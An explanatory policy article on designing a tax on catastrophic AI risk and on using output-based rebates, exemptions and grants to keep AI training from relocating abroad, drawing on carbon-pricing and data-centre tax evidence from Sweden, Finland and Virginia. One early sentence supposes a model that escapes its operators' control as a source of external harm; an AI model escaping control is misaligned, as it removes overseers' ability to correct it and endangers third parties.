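# Output-based rebates and exemptions to limit relocation under a tax on AI risk

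## Taxes on AI risk, relocation and the carbon-pricing model

An output-based rebate returns some or all of a tax to firms in proportion to what they produce at home. Governments that charge industry for carbon emissions use such rebates, along with exemptions and free emission permits, to keep steel and cement makers from moving to countries without a charge. The same tools could accompany a tax on AI risk, which would make AI developers pay for the expected harm their systems impose on other people. No country appears to levy such a tax yet. A country that did would face the relocation problem early, because a company can train and run AI models in any country that has the chips and electricity.

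### Why a developer may take too much risk

A company that builds a powerful AI model collects the revenue from it, but if the model helps someone make a bioweapon or escapes its operators' control, most of the damage falls on people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call this an externality, an uncompensated harm to third parties that market prices don't reflect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the externalities of AI and includes catastrophic risk among them, along with effects on local water and electricity prices, lost jobs and cyberattacks.

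Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $50 million and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the profit. But the company is worth only $10 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million, and it expects to come out $40 million ahead. Suppose also that safeguards costing $20 million would cut the chance of the accident to 1 in 10,000. They would remove $90 million of expected harm, much more than they cost. But they would reduce the company's expected gain from $40 million to $29 million, so it has a reason to skip them.

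A corrective tax charges the company for the harm it would otherwise leave to others. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. Ideally the rate equals the marginal external cost, which is the extra harm to others from one more unit of the activity. In the example, the tax would be $90 million without the safeguards and $9 million with them. The company would then lose $50 million by releasing without the safeguards and earn $20 million by releasing with them, so it buys them.

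The tax works here because it falls when the company adds safeguards. A flat charge of $30 million per release would raise money without making anyone safer, because the company would gain $10 million by releasing without safeguards and lose $1 million by releasing with them.

Faivre and Cen acknowledge that a government has to know the external cost to set the rate, and they call the probability and expected harm of catastrophic risk "inherently speculative". They also note that a firm may treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before, which is most worrying where the harm is irreversible. They recommend taxes as a complement to other rules for AI, and it seems hard to defend a larger role for taxes in dealing with catastrophic risk.

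### What a government could tax

Nobody can meter expected harm the way a utility meters electricity, so in practice a government would tax something that stands in for it.

One possible tax base is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to build a model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, both used training compute as a proxy for capability and risk. They still prefer a different base, partly because compute is an unstable measure. If a developer produces the same 1,000 words or word fragments with half the operations, its tax halves although the economic effect has not changed. Their concern is jobs and public revenue, but the objection also applies to a tax on risk, because a developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model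 and pay less.

Irwin and colleagues favour taxing tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers already bill for. Under a 10% token tax, a provider that charges $1 would owe 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt. The customer's country would collect it, which makes the tax hard to escape by moving servers. This base is a problem for a tax on risk because tokens measure inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. As Faivre and Cen observe, a token tax misses the training that produced the model. Inefficient models also generate far more tokens for the same task, according to National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?*, so a harmless but inefficient model could be taxed more than a dangerous but efficient one.

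Electricity is the easiest tax base to measure and covers both training and inference. It is also the base least related to danger, since a kilowatt-hour used to filter spam is taxed the same as one used to train a model with expert knowledge of pathogens.

Measured risk would be the most suitable basis for the tax. Faivre and Cen discuss a version in which firms owe less if their systems do well on public tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They call this design fragile because regulators would have to keep the tests current and firms might pass them while changing little about the underlying risk. For the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxes on excess profits, but concede that such taxes do not price particular harms at the margin. In the worked example, a 50% profits tax cuts the careless option's profit from $40 million to $20 million and the careful option's from $29 million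 to $14.5 million, so the careless option is still more profitable.

### Where proposals stood in late 2026

Very few of the many people who want to tax AI want to tax its risk. ITEP, a US tax-policy institute, sorts the options before Congress into those that would share the gains more fairly, address specific harms, or acquire a public stake in AI companies. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (August 2026), Gordon and Patel complained that the debate had jumped to "which tax?" before settling what lawmakers wanted a tax to do. The complaint is fair, and it matters here because whether relief from a tax makes sense depends on the tax's purpose.

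Academic work on AI taxes tends to focus on raising revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments could fund themselves if AI displaced most human labour, and explicitly exclude taxes meant to correct harms, including existential risk. They conclude that a compute tax would distort investment as long as humans remain the main consumers, and that token taxes on final use would do better. (Korinek discloses in *Future tax policy* an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI developer Anthropic.) Their conclusion is only weak evidence against a compute tax aimed at risk, because such a tax is meant to discourage some investment in dangerous training.

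*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists measures ranging from data-centre water fees and chip tariffs to a robotaxi tax and a layoff tax. None of the 34 entries uses the danger of a model as its tax base.

The closest legislation to an AI levy is in Virginia, where lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Because it taxes electricity use, it would treat a safe and an unsafe training run alike if both used the same amount of power.

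Taxes on AI were still only proposals in Congress. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described progressives' plans as ranging from token taxes to an excise on data-centre energy. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would impose a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to seed a public fund. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts", according to a co-sponsor quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Senator Ron Wyden released a discussion draft that would impose an excise on the gross receipts of data-centre services and end several tax breaks for data centres. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) took the draft seriously in November, but considered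 the loss of tax breaks more likely to pass than the whole package.

Even the simpler tax bases remain contested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, have proposed token taxes. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubted that anyone could define a token. Companies already bill by the token, so a tax on units of risk will face a stronger version of this objection.

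### Leakage

Leakage is the rise in a harm or activity abroad caused by taxing it at home. In a steel example, again with invented numbers, a country charges $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Its mills emit 2 tonnes for every tonne of steel, so each tonne of steel now costs $100 more to make. The mills lose 100,000 tonnes of orders, and their emissions fall by 200,000 tonnes. Foreign mills take 60,000 tonnes of those orders and emit 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each, so their emissions rise by 150,000 tonnes, which offsets three-quarters of the domestic reduction.

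If a tax on AI risk leads a developer to move a training run with an expected harm of $100 million to a data centre abroad, the risk recorded at home falls by $100 million but the risk to the world stays the same. If the host country supervises training less closely, the tax leaves the world worse off.

The comparison holds because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, and a model that can help design a pathogen threatens people far from where it was trained. Data centres' demands on water and power are more local, so a data centre that moves away relieves its old neighbours, even if it burdens new ones. The carbon model therefore suits a tax on AI risk better than it suits the data-centre taxes that legislators are writing.

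Faivre and Cen warn that data-centre taxes give firms a reason to move computation to another state or country, and that firms could shift data centres, training, ownership of intellectual property or reported profits. For a tax on risk, these are separate problems, because what matters is where training happens and who supervises it. A company that books its profits in a low-tax country but trains in the same place as before reduces tax revenue without moving the risk.

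To limit leakage, Faivre and Cen propose that jurisdictions adopt taxes together or, failing that, tax consumption, which is harder to relocate. Coordination would be better if countries could agree on it, because a consumption tax, like the token tax, misses training. Taxing training would cover the dangerous activity but give developers a reason to move it elsewhere. Faivre and Cen also discuss exemptions, but mostly for purposes other than limiting relocation, such as sparing small developers or rewarding firms that meet safety benchmarks. They warn that every exemption adds definitions to enforce and opportunities to game the rules, and that well-resourced AI firms will lobby to shape exemptions in their own favour.

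A government could also try to penalise companies that move abroad. In November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres in other countries, as the Associated Press reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details. Such a penalty might keep domestic companies from leaving, but foreign rivals could still take over work that a domestic tax on risk had made more expensive.

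### How carbon pricing keeps industry at home

A country with a carbon price can also charge foreign producers, through a border charge on imports, or it can lower the cost to its own producers. Kaufman, Larsen and King (2020) argue for the second option in *Output-Based Rebates*. The government taxes firms in exposed industries on their actual emissions but pays them for each unit they produce, at a rate based on a typical producer's emissions. It does not have to work out the carbon content of foreign goods, which is the hardest part of a border charge.

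Canada runs such a system, with a benchmark for grey cement of 0.733 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product. Every cement maker receives credit for that much carbon on each tonne it makes. A plant that emits less than the benchmark gets back more than it pays in tax, and one that emits more gets back less than it pays.

Under emissions trading, where firms must hold a permit (an allowance) for each tonne they emit, the government can hand out some allowances free instead of paying cash. The basic formula is:

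**free allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor**

Output is what the plant produces in the year. The benchmark is a standard rate of emissions per unit of product, the same for every plant that makes it. The assistance factor, usually between 0 and 1, is the share of emissions at that standard rate that the government chooses to cover.

A hypothetical steel plant makes 1 million tonnes of steel a year and emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The benchmark is 1.8 and the assistance factor is 0.9, so the plant receives 1,000,000 × 1.8 × 0.9 = 1,620,000 free allowances and has to buy the rest of the allowances it needs at $50 each. The second column shows the same plant after a retrofit that cuts its emissions to 1.7 tonnes per tonne of steel.

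| | Before the retrofit | After the retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 2,000,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Free allowances | 1,620,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Allowances to buy | 380,000 | 80,000 |
| Cost with free allowances | $19 million | $4 million |
| Cost without free allowances | $100 million | $85 million |

Free allowances cut the plant's bill by $81 million, which is its reason to stay. The retrofit saves $15 million with or without them, because the allocation depends on the plant's steel output and the common benchmark, not on its own emissions. The plant would break even if it emitted 1.62 tonnes per tonne of steel, which is the benchmark multiplied by the assistance factor. Under a carbon tax, a cash rebate of $81 million would have the same effect.

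Kaufman and colleagues note that producers who receive this relief may not need to raise their prices, so customers have less reason to cut back on carbon-intensive goods. A rebate on AI could likewise keep risky models cheap to use.

To apply the formula to AI, a government would replace emissions with measured risk, tonnes of steel with some unit of AI work done domestically, and emissions per tonne with risk per unit of that work (its risk intensity). This is harder for AI than for steel because there is no agreed unit for AI risk or AI work, whereas carbon dioxide is the same gas whichever plant emits it and steel is sold by weight.

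Whatever units a government chose, the rebate would have to keep the work in the country and still reward safer training. A full exemption might keep the work there, but the developer in the first example would again come out $11 million ahead by skipping the safeguards. A tax on measured risk with no rebate or exemption would reward safer training, but only for as long as the developer stayed to pay it.

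## Testing whether AI work would move abroad

If a developer would have stayed anyway, the government loses revenue by giving it a rebate and doesn't keep any training runs from moving abroad. So before offering relief, the government needs to know which AI work the tax would drive abroad. The EU uses a formula to answer this question for carbon, and its record gives reason for caution.

### How the EU decides which industries might leave

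The European Union gives each industrial sector in its emissions trading system a score, the carbon-leakage indicator:

**indicator = trade intensity × emission intensity**

Trade intensity is the sector's imports from and exports to countries outside the system, divided by its turnover plus those imports. Emission intensity is kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays its suppliers. For 2021 to 2030, a sector counts as at risk if the product of the two is above 0.2, and its plants get free allowances for 100% of the benchmark. For most other sectors, the share started at 30% and falls to zero by 2030. A sector between 0.15 and 0.2 can request an assessment of its profit margins and its scope for cutting emissions.

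An invented steel sector has a turnover of €20 billion, exports of €4 billion and imports of €5 billion, which gives a trade intensity of 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36. It emits 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide on value added of €5 billion, or 6 kilograms per euro. Multiplying the two results gives a score of 2.16, more than ten times the threshold. A furniture sector with the same trade intensity but only 0.1 kilograms per euro scores 0.036 and doesn't qualify.

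This formula replaced a looser one. From 2013 to 2020 a sector qualified if its carbon costs reached 5% of value added and its trade intensity exceeded 10%, or if either figure passed 30%. A sector could therefore qualify on trade intensity alone, even if it emitted very little.

Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014) tested the old rule in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*. In 2009 their interviewers phoned managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries and asked whether carbon pricing would force them to outsource production or close the site. Without telling the managers, the interviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no effect, 3 meant losing at least a tenth of production or jobs, and 5 meant losing the whole site. They also asked how the answer would change if the firm received free allowances for 80% of its emissions. This second question is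 more useful because it shows how much the relief would reduce the risk of relocation.

The economic argument is simple. Let *P*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) be the chance that firm *i* leaves when it receives compensation *s*ᵢ, and let *D*ᵢ be the damage if it goes, measured in lost jobs or leaked emissions. A government with a fixed budget minimises total expected damage, Σ *D*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ), when one more euro does equal good at every firm it pays:

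**−*D*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ′(*s*ᵢ) = λ**

Here *P*ᵢ′ is the change in the chance of leaving per extra euro, and λ is the same for every recipient. A firm that is certain to leave or certain to stay should get nothing. Suppose two mills employ 1,000 people each, and €10 million would cut mill A's chance of leaving from 90% to 88% or mill B's from 30% to 10%. The money would save an expected 20 jobs at A or 200 at B, but ranking the mills by their risk of leaving would put A first in line for payment.

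By this standard, the EU was paying firms far more than it needed to. Martin and colleagues calculated that an efficient allocation would cut the total risk of job loss by more than half at no extra cost. In a companion paper, *On the Empirical Content of Carbon Leakage Criteria in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2014), they used interviews with almost 400 managers at regulated firms and found that leakage risk rose strongly with carbon intensity but not with overall trade exposure. They estimated that better criteria could raise up to €3 billion more a year from auctions without increasing the risk of relocation.

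The current formula partly addresses this, since a sector with negligible emissions can no longer qualify on trade alone. But it still ranks sectors by how exposed they look, when it should rank them by how much the relief would change their decisions.

Firms may not move as their managers expect, and a manager who suspects that predicting relocation will bring free allowances has a reason to exaggerate the risk. In a survey of hundreds of firms this may not matter much, because if they all exaggerate by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same. A survey of the leading AI developers would cover only a handful of companies, all of which would know exactly how much they could gain from their answers.

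### An exposure test for AI developers

A version for AI could replace emissions with the tax bill and trade with the sales a developer might lose:

**exposure = (tax due ÷ value added) × share of sales open to foreign rivals**

A hypothetical developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year and pays cloud companies $6 billion for computing, so its value added is $4 billion. It owes $400 million in tax on AI risk, or 10% of value added. Customers who account for 60% of its sales could switch to rivals that train their models in countries without the tax. The developer's exposure is therefore 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06.

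This score can't be compared directly with the EU's threshold of 0.2, because the EU's number is in kilograms per euro and the AI version is a share of value added. At a carbon price of €80 a tonne, 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide costs 1.6 cents, so the EU's threshold translates to 0.016. The developer scores nearly four times that, but an official who compared its score with 0.2 would wrongly conclude that the developer was safe. If the carbon price fell to €40, the translated threshold would fall to 0.008, even though nothing about AI had changed.

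Even 0.016 would be a poor guide. EU legislators chose their threshold for manufacturers, whose furnaces and kilns stay in place for decades, and no one has checked it against the behaviour of AI companies. The EU's trade measure also counts goods that already cross its border, while the AI version counts customers who might switch. A government would have to set its own threshold, largely by guesswork at first.

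A measure based on value added also gives different scores to developers that rent computing and those that own it. If the same developer owned its data centres, it might pay outside suppliers only $2 billion, for power and maintenance. Its value added would then be $8 billion and its exposure 0.03, half its score when renting, even though its tax, customers and rivals are the same. The test should therefore treat rented and owned computing alike, for instance by subtracting the yearly cost of owned data centres as if the developer paid rent on them.

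### Training, inference and research staff

The company-wide score also hides large differences between activities. Training earns no revenue until someone uses the model, so it has no meaningful share of value added. The table below divides the tax by the cost of each activity instead. It also replaces the share of sales open to rivals with the share of work that could be done abroad, because a developer can train a model in another country and sell it at home even without foreign rivals. The table uses the developer from the example, and all the figures are invented.

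| | Yearly cost | Tax | Tax as share of cost | Share that could go abroad | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $2 billion | $360 million | 18% | 70% | 0.126 |
| Inference | $4 billion | $40 million | 1% | 30% | 0.003 |
| Research staff | $1 billion | None | 0% | 20% | 0 |

Training is the AI work most likely to move abroad, because no customer is waiting for a reply and the computers can be far away. XTX Markets, a London trading firm that builds machine-learning models to trade with, runs its research on a supercomputer in Iceland, according to A-Team Insight, and uses more than 25,000 graphics chips. It chose the Finnish town of Kajaani for its own data centres partly because of its cheap electricity, cold climate and tax incentives. A developer still needs a site with enough power and chips, and export controls on advanced chips can rule out some countries. A half-finished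 data centre is also expensive to abandon. The test should therefore separate the next training site, which a developer can still put almost anywhere, from those it has already built or started building.

Under a tax on risk, the most dangerous runs are the most likely to move abroad. In the earlier example of a model release, the tax was $90 million without safeguards and $9 million with them. If moving the work abroad cost $20 million, only the developer without safeguards would leave. An average exposure for the whole industry would therefore understate the harm that moves with these runs.

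Inference is harder to move, mainly because replies take longer to arrive from far away. The delay is a serious drawback for a voice assistant but hardly matters for a program that summarises documents overnight. The law is less of an obstacle, since EU firms may use data centres outside Europe if those centres meet the EU's privacy rules, as Johansson, Kriström and Falck (2023) note in *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium*. But inference can leak even if no server moves, because customers can switch to a foreign developer. The share of sales open to foreign rivals should therefore be put back into the test for inference.

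Researchers would feel a tax on AI risk only indirectly, if their employer moved them or cut its research. Governments compete for them. Computer Weekly reported that Finland was cutting its flat income tax for foreign key employees from 32% to 25% in January 2026, for up to seven years each, but gave no figures on how many people this attracted. The best evidence comes from patents. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) found that a 1% rise in the share of income left after tax increased the number of foreign star inventors in a country by about 1%, but the number of home-grown ones by only about 0.03%. So foreign researchers might be quite mobile and local ones barely at all. In either case, where a lab employs its researchers is a poor guide to where its dangerous work happens, because XTX's case suggests that a lab could send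 its training abroad without moving any of them.

### Sweden's tax cut for data centres

None of this shows how strongly computing responds to a tax. The nearest evidence comes from electricity taxes on data centres. Sweden cut its electricity tax for them by about 98% in January 2017, from 32.5 öre per kilowatt-hour to 0.5 öre (100 öre make a krona). Since the tax had cost about as much as the electricity itself, the cut roughly halved what a qualifying data centre paid for electricity. The lower rate lasted until July 2023.

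Johansson and colleagues asked whether this left Sweden better off. They used a general-equilibrium model, which includes the tax cut's effects on other markets, such as higher electricity prices for other users when data centres use more. They assume that multinational owners shift their profits out of Sweden, so the country gains only if electricity use grows enough to replace the lost tax revenue. Whether it does depends on the tax elasticity, the percentage change in electricity use for each 1% change in the tax. Revenue is the tax rate times the electricity used, so a 1% cut avoids losing revenue only if use rises by at least 1%, which means an elasticity of −1 or lower.

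The estimates fell far short, at about −0.05 to −0.13, which means a 10% tax cut raises electricity use by roughly 1%. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the tax cut probably cost Sweden more than it brought in.

Those elasticities could still mean substantial relocation, because the Swedish tax cut was so large. If the same response held from 32.5 öre down to 0.5, electricity use would be about 24% to 69% higher. A tax cut can therefore fail the revenue test by a wide margin and still attract a lot of computing. The regressions also hold the sector's value added constant, so they would miss part of the effect of any new data centre that raised it. They use only 12 years of figures for two broad computing sectors, and Johansson and colleagues warn that the correlation could be spurious.

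They also had records on 135 applicants for the lower rate, and compared those the tax agency accepted with those it refused. Accepted data centres used an estimated 9,811 megawatt-hours more a year than refused ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). The estimated effect was 1,899 megawatt-hours at the median and 28,599 at the 90th percentile, so the biggest users may have responded most. The comparison is unreliable because the two groups were so different to begin with. Domestic firms made 51 of the 56 refused applications, and the agency accepted every application from a US-owned group.

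The missing data are a bigger problem. No one collected electricity use at each site before 2017, so a before-and-after comparison is impossible. The records also cover only firms that applied for the Swedish rate, so they omit data centres that chose Finland and can't show whether one that came to Sweden would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The timing of investments doesn't settle whether the tax cut attracted them either. Facebook opened a data centre in the northern city of Luleå in 2013, before the cut, and Amazon and Microsoft opened theirs in Sweden after it.

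The Swedish National Audit Office's *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* found that the government had introduced the lower rate on weak groundwork and never evaluated it. The lower rate had reduced state revenue by just over SEK 1.3 billion by 2021. It had helped 80 companies, against a forecast of 235, and most of the money had gone to a few large ones.

Part of the reason was how the tax agency defined the user of the electricity, which had nothing to do with relocation. *Attracting Multinational Tech-Companies Through Environmental Tax Incentives* (Lind, 2021) describes how the agency ruled in 2018 that only the firm controlling the computers counted as the user. Co-location centres, which rent out space for other companies' machines, lost the lower rate, while Facebook, Google and Amazon kept it because they ran their own centres. Co-location tenants could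 apply for themselves, but many used too little electricity to qualify or had no separate record of their use. Lind reports that several domestic centres closed.

The ruling left the lower rate with the companies that had the most choice about where to build, which are the companies a relocation test is meant to favor. But this result was an accident of EU state-aid law, and no one had asked whether those companies would have come without the lower rate. A tax on AI risk would raise the same question of who counts as the taxpayer, because many developers train on rented machines. If the cloud company pays the tax, the test should measure that company's exposure rather than the developer's.

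Sources disagree about what happened after Sweden ended the lower rate in 2023. Computer Weekly's *Finland government tax proposal worries datacentre investors* says the change shifted new building to Finland, where 22 data centres opened in 2024. Capacity's *Will Finland's move to cut data centre tax breaks damage investment?* (2025) describes the Swedish market as booming after the change. Neither article gives figures for Sweden before and after the change. Both could be right, since demand for data centres was growing quickly and the Swedish market may have grown, but more slowly than it would have with the lower rate.

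### Finland raises its rate

Finland is a cleaner case because it removed a tax break while developers were choosing sites for AI. It had taxed large data centres' electricity at a reduced rate since 2014, and in March 2025 the government said it would end this. According to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Changes to excise duties in 2026*, the tax rose from 0.05 to 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour on 1 July 2026. A finance committee report from the Finnish Parliament, *Valiokunnan mietintö VaVM 28/2025 vp* (2025), puts the expected extra revenue at €47 million a year, which implies that data centres were using about 2.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

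The Finnish government had planned to reduce the effect on qualifying data centres with a tax credit, which the IEA's *Lowering electricity tax level of class II* still listed in May 2026. It dropped the plan on 1 September. According to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026), the support would have cost around €30 million a year, and the finance minister, Riikka Purra, said that Finland's appeal to investors didn't depend on tax subsidies.

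Investors had said otherwise. In August 2025 XTX, which had planned to spend more than €1 billion in Kajaani, said it was reviewing its long-term plans because of the tax. In the same statement, quoted in Nordic Property News' *YIT continues collaboration with XTX Markets in Kajaani*, XTX said it was going ahead with its second data centre there, but many reports left this out. The warning therefore applied to later phases that XTX hadn't yet paid for.

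The extra tax was modest. XTX's first building has room for 22.5 megawatts of computing, on which the company would owe about €4.3 million a year more than before at full load, excluding cooling. If all five planned buildings were that size, the increase would be about €22 million a year, or around 2% of the construction budget. That is enough to matter for a site that will run for 15 years, but probably not enough to make a company abandon a half-finished building.

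Google was the larger worry. MTV Uutiset reported concern inside the governing coalition that the tax would lead Google to drop investments worth billions in Kajaani and Muhos. On 9 September 2026, Google (2026) announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland over 2027 and 2028, with Kajaani and Muhos among the sites. The higher rate had taken effect ten weeks earlier, and the government had abandoned the tax credit eight days before the announcement. Hong (2026), in *Meet the data center capital of Europe*, put the combined investments of Google, Microsoft and TikTok in Finland at more than $30.2 billion.

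This is good evidence that a tax of about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour doesn't drive all data centres out of a country, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. Google is unlikely to have prepared a €13 billion plan in eight days, so it probably settled much of it while a tax credit was still on offer. It might also have invested more at the old rate. Finland had other attractions too, including a cold climate and a stable grid, according to Euronext. Google also signed a 22-year contract for up to half the output of one of the country's two nuclear plants. Because power is scarce elsewhere, a developer may accept a higher tax in a country that can supply it.

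The charge was also small compared with a serious tax on AI risk. A 100-megawatt training run lasting 90 days would use 216 gigawatt-hours and owe an extra €4.7 million in Finland, or about $5.5 million. The careless developer's $90 million tax is about sixteen times as much, so the Finnish case doesn't show how a company would respond to a bill of that size.

Virginia's new electricity tax on data centres may eventually provide another test. The state began charging them 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, but National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) explains that it kept the sales-tax exemption for their equipment. The Uptime Institute's *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* (2026) adds that the tax runs only to June 2028 and that the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. A temporary, capped tax is unlikely to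 drive away a data centre meant to run for decades, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of how a permanent tax would affect location.

### Threats and moves by AI developers

XTX is a trading firm, and the fears about Google came from politicians. The best-known recent case of a leading developer considering leaving concerned a corporate restructuring, not tax. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring plan. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The following month it reached an agreement with California's attorney general, completed the restructuring and stayed.

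Developers have also expanded abroad without a tax. In 2025 OpenAI announced data-centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, where power and investors were available, while it continued to build in the United States. If the United States had introduced a tax on AI risk that spring, both projects would have looked like leakage. Before a government announces a tax, it needs a record of where developers already plan to build, or it will blame the tax for projects that developers would have built abroad anyway.

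No developer in these cases moved training out of a country because of a tax. That should lower a government's estimate of the danger, but not by much, since developers have not yet faced a tax on risk. Until they do, signed contracts deserve more weight than statements that plans are "under review", because a developer that has reserved power and ordered chips for a foreign site would lose money if it were bluffing.

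### Bitcoin mining as the extreme case

Bitcoin mining shows what near-total leakage would look like. Miners earn new bitcoin and fees by running specialised computers that compete to add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger. When China banned mining in 2021, much of the industry moved to Kazakhstan, where electricity was cheap and the rules were looser. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kazakhstan became the second-largest mining country and suffered power cuts.

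Banning bitcoin mining in one country does little to reduce the total because the network pays out a fixed amount of bitcoin per block, however many miners compete for it. When one country's miners switch off, every remaining miner earns a larger share, so mining elsewhere is more profitable until new machines replace the lost capacity. The machines are easy to ship, need few staff and can run off the grid. If the price of bitcoin doesn't change, the replacement rate, the amount of foreign activity that appears for each unit lost at home, should end up close to one.

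The move's effect on emissions is far less certain. Ibañez and colleagues assume that displaced mining spreads across other countries in proportion to the mining already there, and do not measure where it went. They cite an earlier forecast of the Chinese ban, which found that global emissions would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out in that way but rise by 4.4% if they went wherever was most profitable. The ban also did not end all mining in China, which still has 15% of the world's mining in their model for the period from February 2022.

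AI training shares some of these features, since the chips are portable and the work doesn't need to be near its customers. But when a domestic developer cancels a training run, no fixed sum of money passes to foreign developers. They gain only if they win its customers or take its place in a race, and they may lack the staff or chips to do either. So the replacement rate is probably below one when a developer cancels a run. If the developer moves the run abroad instead, the rate is one by definition.

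## Choosing between an exemption, a fixed grant and a rebate

Once a government knows which AI work a tax would drive abroad, it can exempt that work, charge it a reduced rate, pay the developer a fixed grant or pay a rebate on each unit of output. These options can be worth about the same to the developer when the tax starts, but they differ in how much the developer gains afterwards from making its models safer and from producing one more unit at home.

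### The reward for lowering risk

With a tax and a rebate in place, a developer's cost of producing one unit of output is:

**unit cost = *c*(*r*) + τ*r* − *b***

Here *r* is the risk intensity (measured risk per unit of output), τ is the tax per unit of risk, and *b* is the rebate per unit of output. The cost of production before tax, *c*(*r*), rises as *r* falls because safeguards cost money.

A developer that wants the lowest unit cost keeps reducing risk until the next reduction costs as much as it saves. If *b* stays the same whatever the developer's own risk intensity, removing one unit of risk saves τ, and the developer stops where:

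**−*c*′(*r*) = τ**

The left side is the cost of removing one more unit of risk. The rebate doesn't appear in this condition, so changing its size leaves the reward for safety at τ. A government can keep *b* independent of the developer by setting it to the tax times a fixed benchmark, as Canada does for cement.

An exemption removes the tax, so the unit cost is *c*(*r*) and making a model safer saves the developer no tax. A reduced rate keeps part of the incentive to reduce risk, so a developer that pays 20% of the tax saves 0.2τ for each unit of risk it removes.

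If a developer's relief grows by *k* for each extra unit of its own risk, its reward for removing a unit is τ − *k*, where τ is the tax per unit. An exemption cancels the developer's whole tax bill, so *k* = τ and the reward is zero. With a fixed benchmark, *k* = 0 and the reward is the full τ. An official can therefore test any proposed relief by working out how much of it a developer would lose by becoming safer.

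Suppose the tax is $10 per unit of risk and a developer has a risk intensity of 1.0, so it owes $10 on each unit of output. A safety measure costing $3 per unit of output would cut its risk intensity to 0.6 and its tax to $6. The table shows how much the developer's unit cost rises under each form of relief, compared with having no tax and no safety measure.

| | Rise in unit cost without the measure | Rise in unit cost with the measure | Does the developer adopt it? | Resulting risk intensity |
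|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tax | $10 | $9 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Exemption | $0 | $3 | No | 1.0 |
| Reduced rate (80% off) | $2 | $4.20 | No | 1.0 |
| Full tax with a fixed grant | $10 | $9 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Full tax with a rebate of $8 per unit | $2 | $1 | Yes | 0.6 |

The table leaves the grant out of unit cost because the developer receives the same sum however much it produces.

The reduced rate and the rebate are each worth $8 a unit to a developer that has done nothing about safety. If the developer adopts the measure, its tax bill before relief falls from $10 to $6, and the 80% reduction is then worth only $4.80. The developer saves $4 in tax but loses $3.20 in relief, which leaves 80 cents to set against the measure's $3 cost. The rebate is still worth $8 after adoption, so a developer that receives it keeps the full $4 saving.

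A smaller discount would preserve the incentive but lose most of the relief. The measure removes 0.4 units of risk for $3, or $7.50 per unit, so the developer buys it only if the tax is at least $7.50 per unit of risk after the discount. The discount can therefore be no more than 25%, and at 25% the developer's unit cost would rise by $7.50, compared with $1 under the rebate.

The rebate costs the government more. After adopting the measure, the developer owes $6 and receives $8, so the government pays it a net $2 per unit of output. The $8 rebate equals the tax on 0.8 units of risk, so the benchmark *b* is 0.8. If the industry's average risk intensity is also 0.8, payments from riskier developers cover payments to safer ones. Changing *b* would alter that balance but not which safety measures are worth buying.

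### The decision to produce at home

Suppose the developer's unit cost was $100 before the tax, and it can't charge more than $105 without losing its customers to a foreign rival. It could do the same work abroad, untaxed, for $103 a unit and earn $2. At home it would lose $4 a unit under the full tax, but it would earn $5 with the exemption, $3 with the reduced rate and $4 with the rebate. So it would relocate only under the full tax.

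Whether a fixed grant prevents relocation depends on whether the developer must stay to receive it. Suppose the developer produces 1 million units a year and the government gives it $8 million based on past output. If the developer can keep the grant after leaving, it makes $10 million abroad and $4 million at home, so it moves. If it loses the grant by leaving, it makes only $2 million abroad, so it stays.

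But the government also has to decide how much a developer must produce at home to count as staying. If 10,000 units were enough to keep the grant, the developer could move the rest of its production abroad and still make about $9.9 million. The government could prevent this by paying the grant in proportion to home output, but the grant would then be a rebate.

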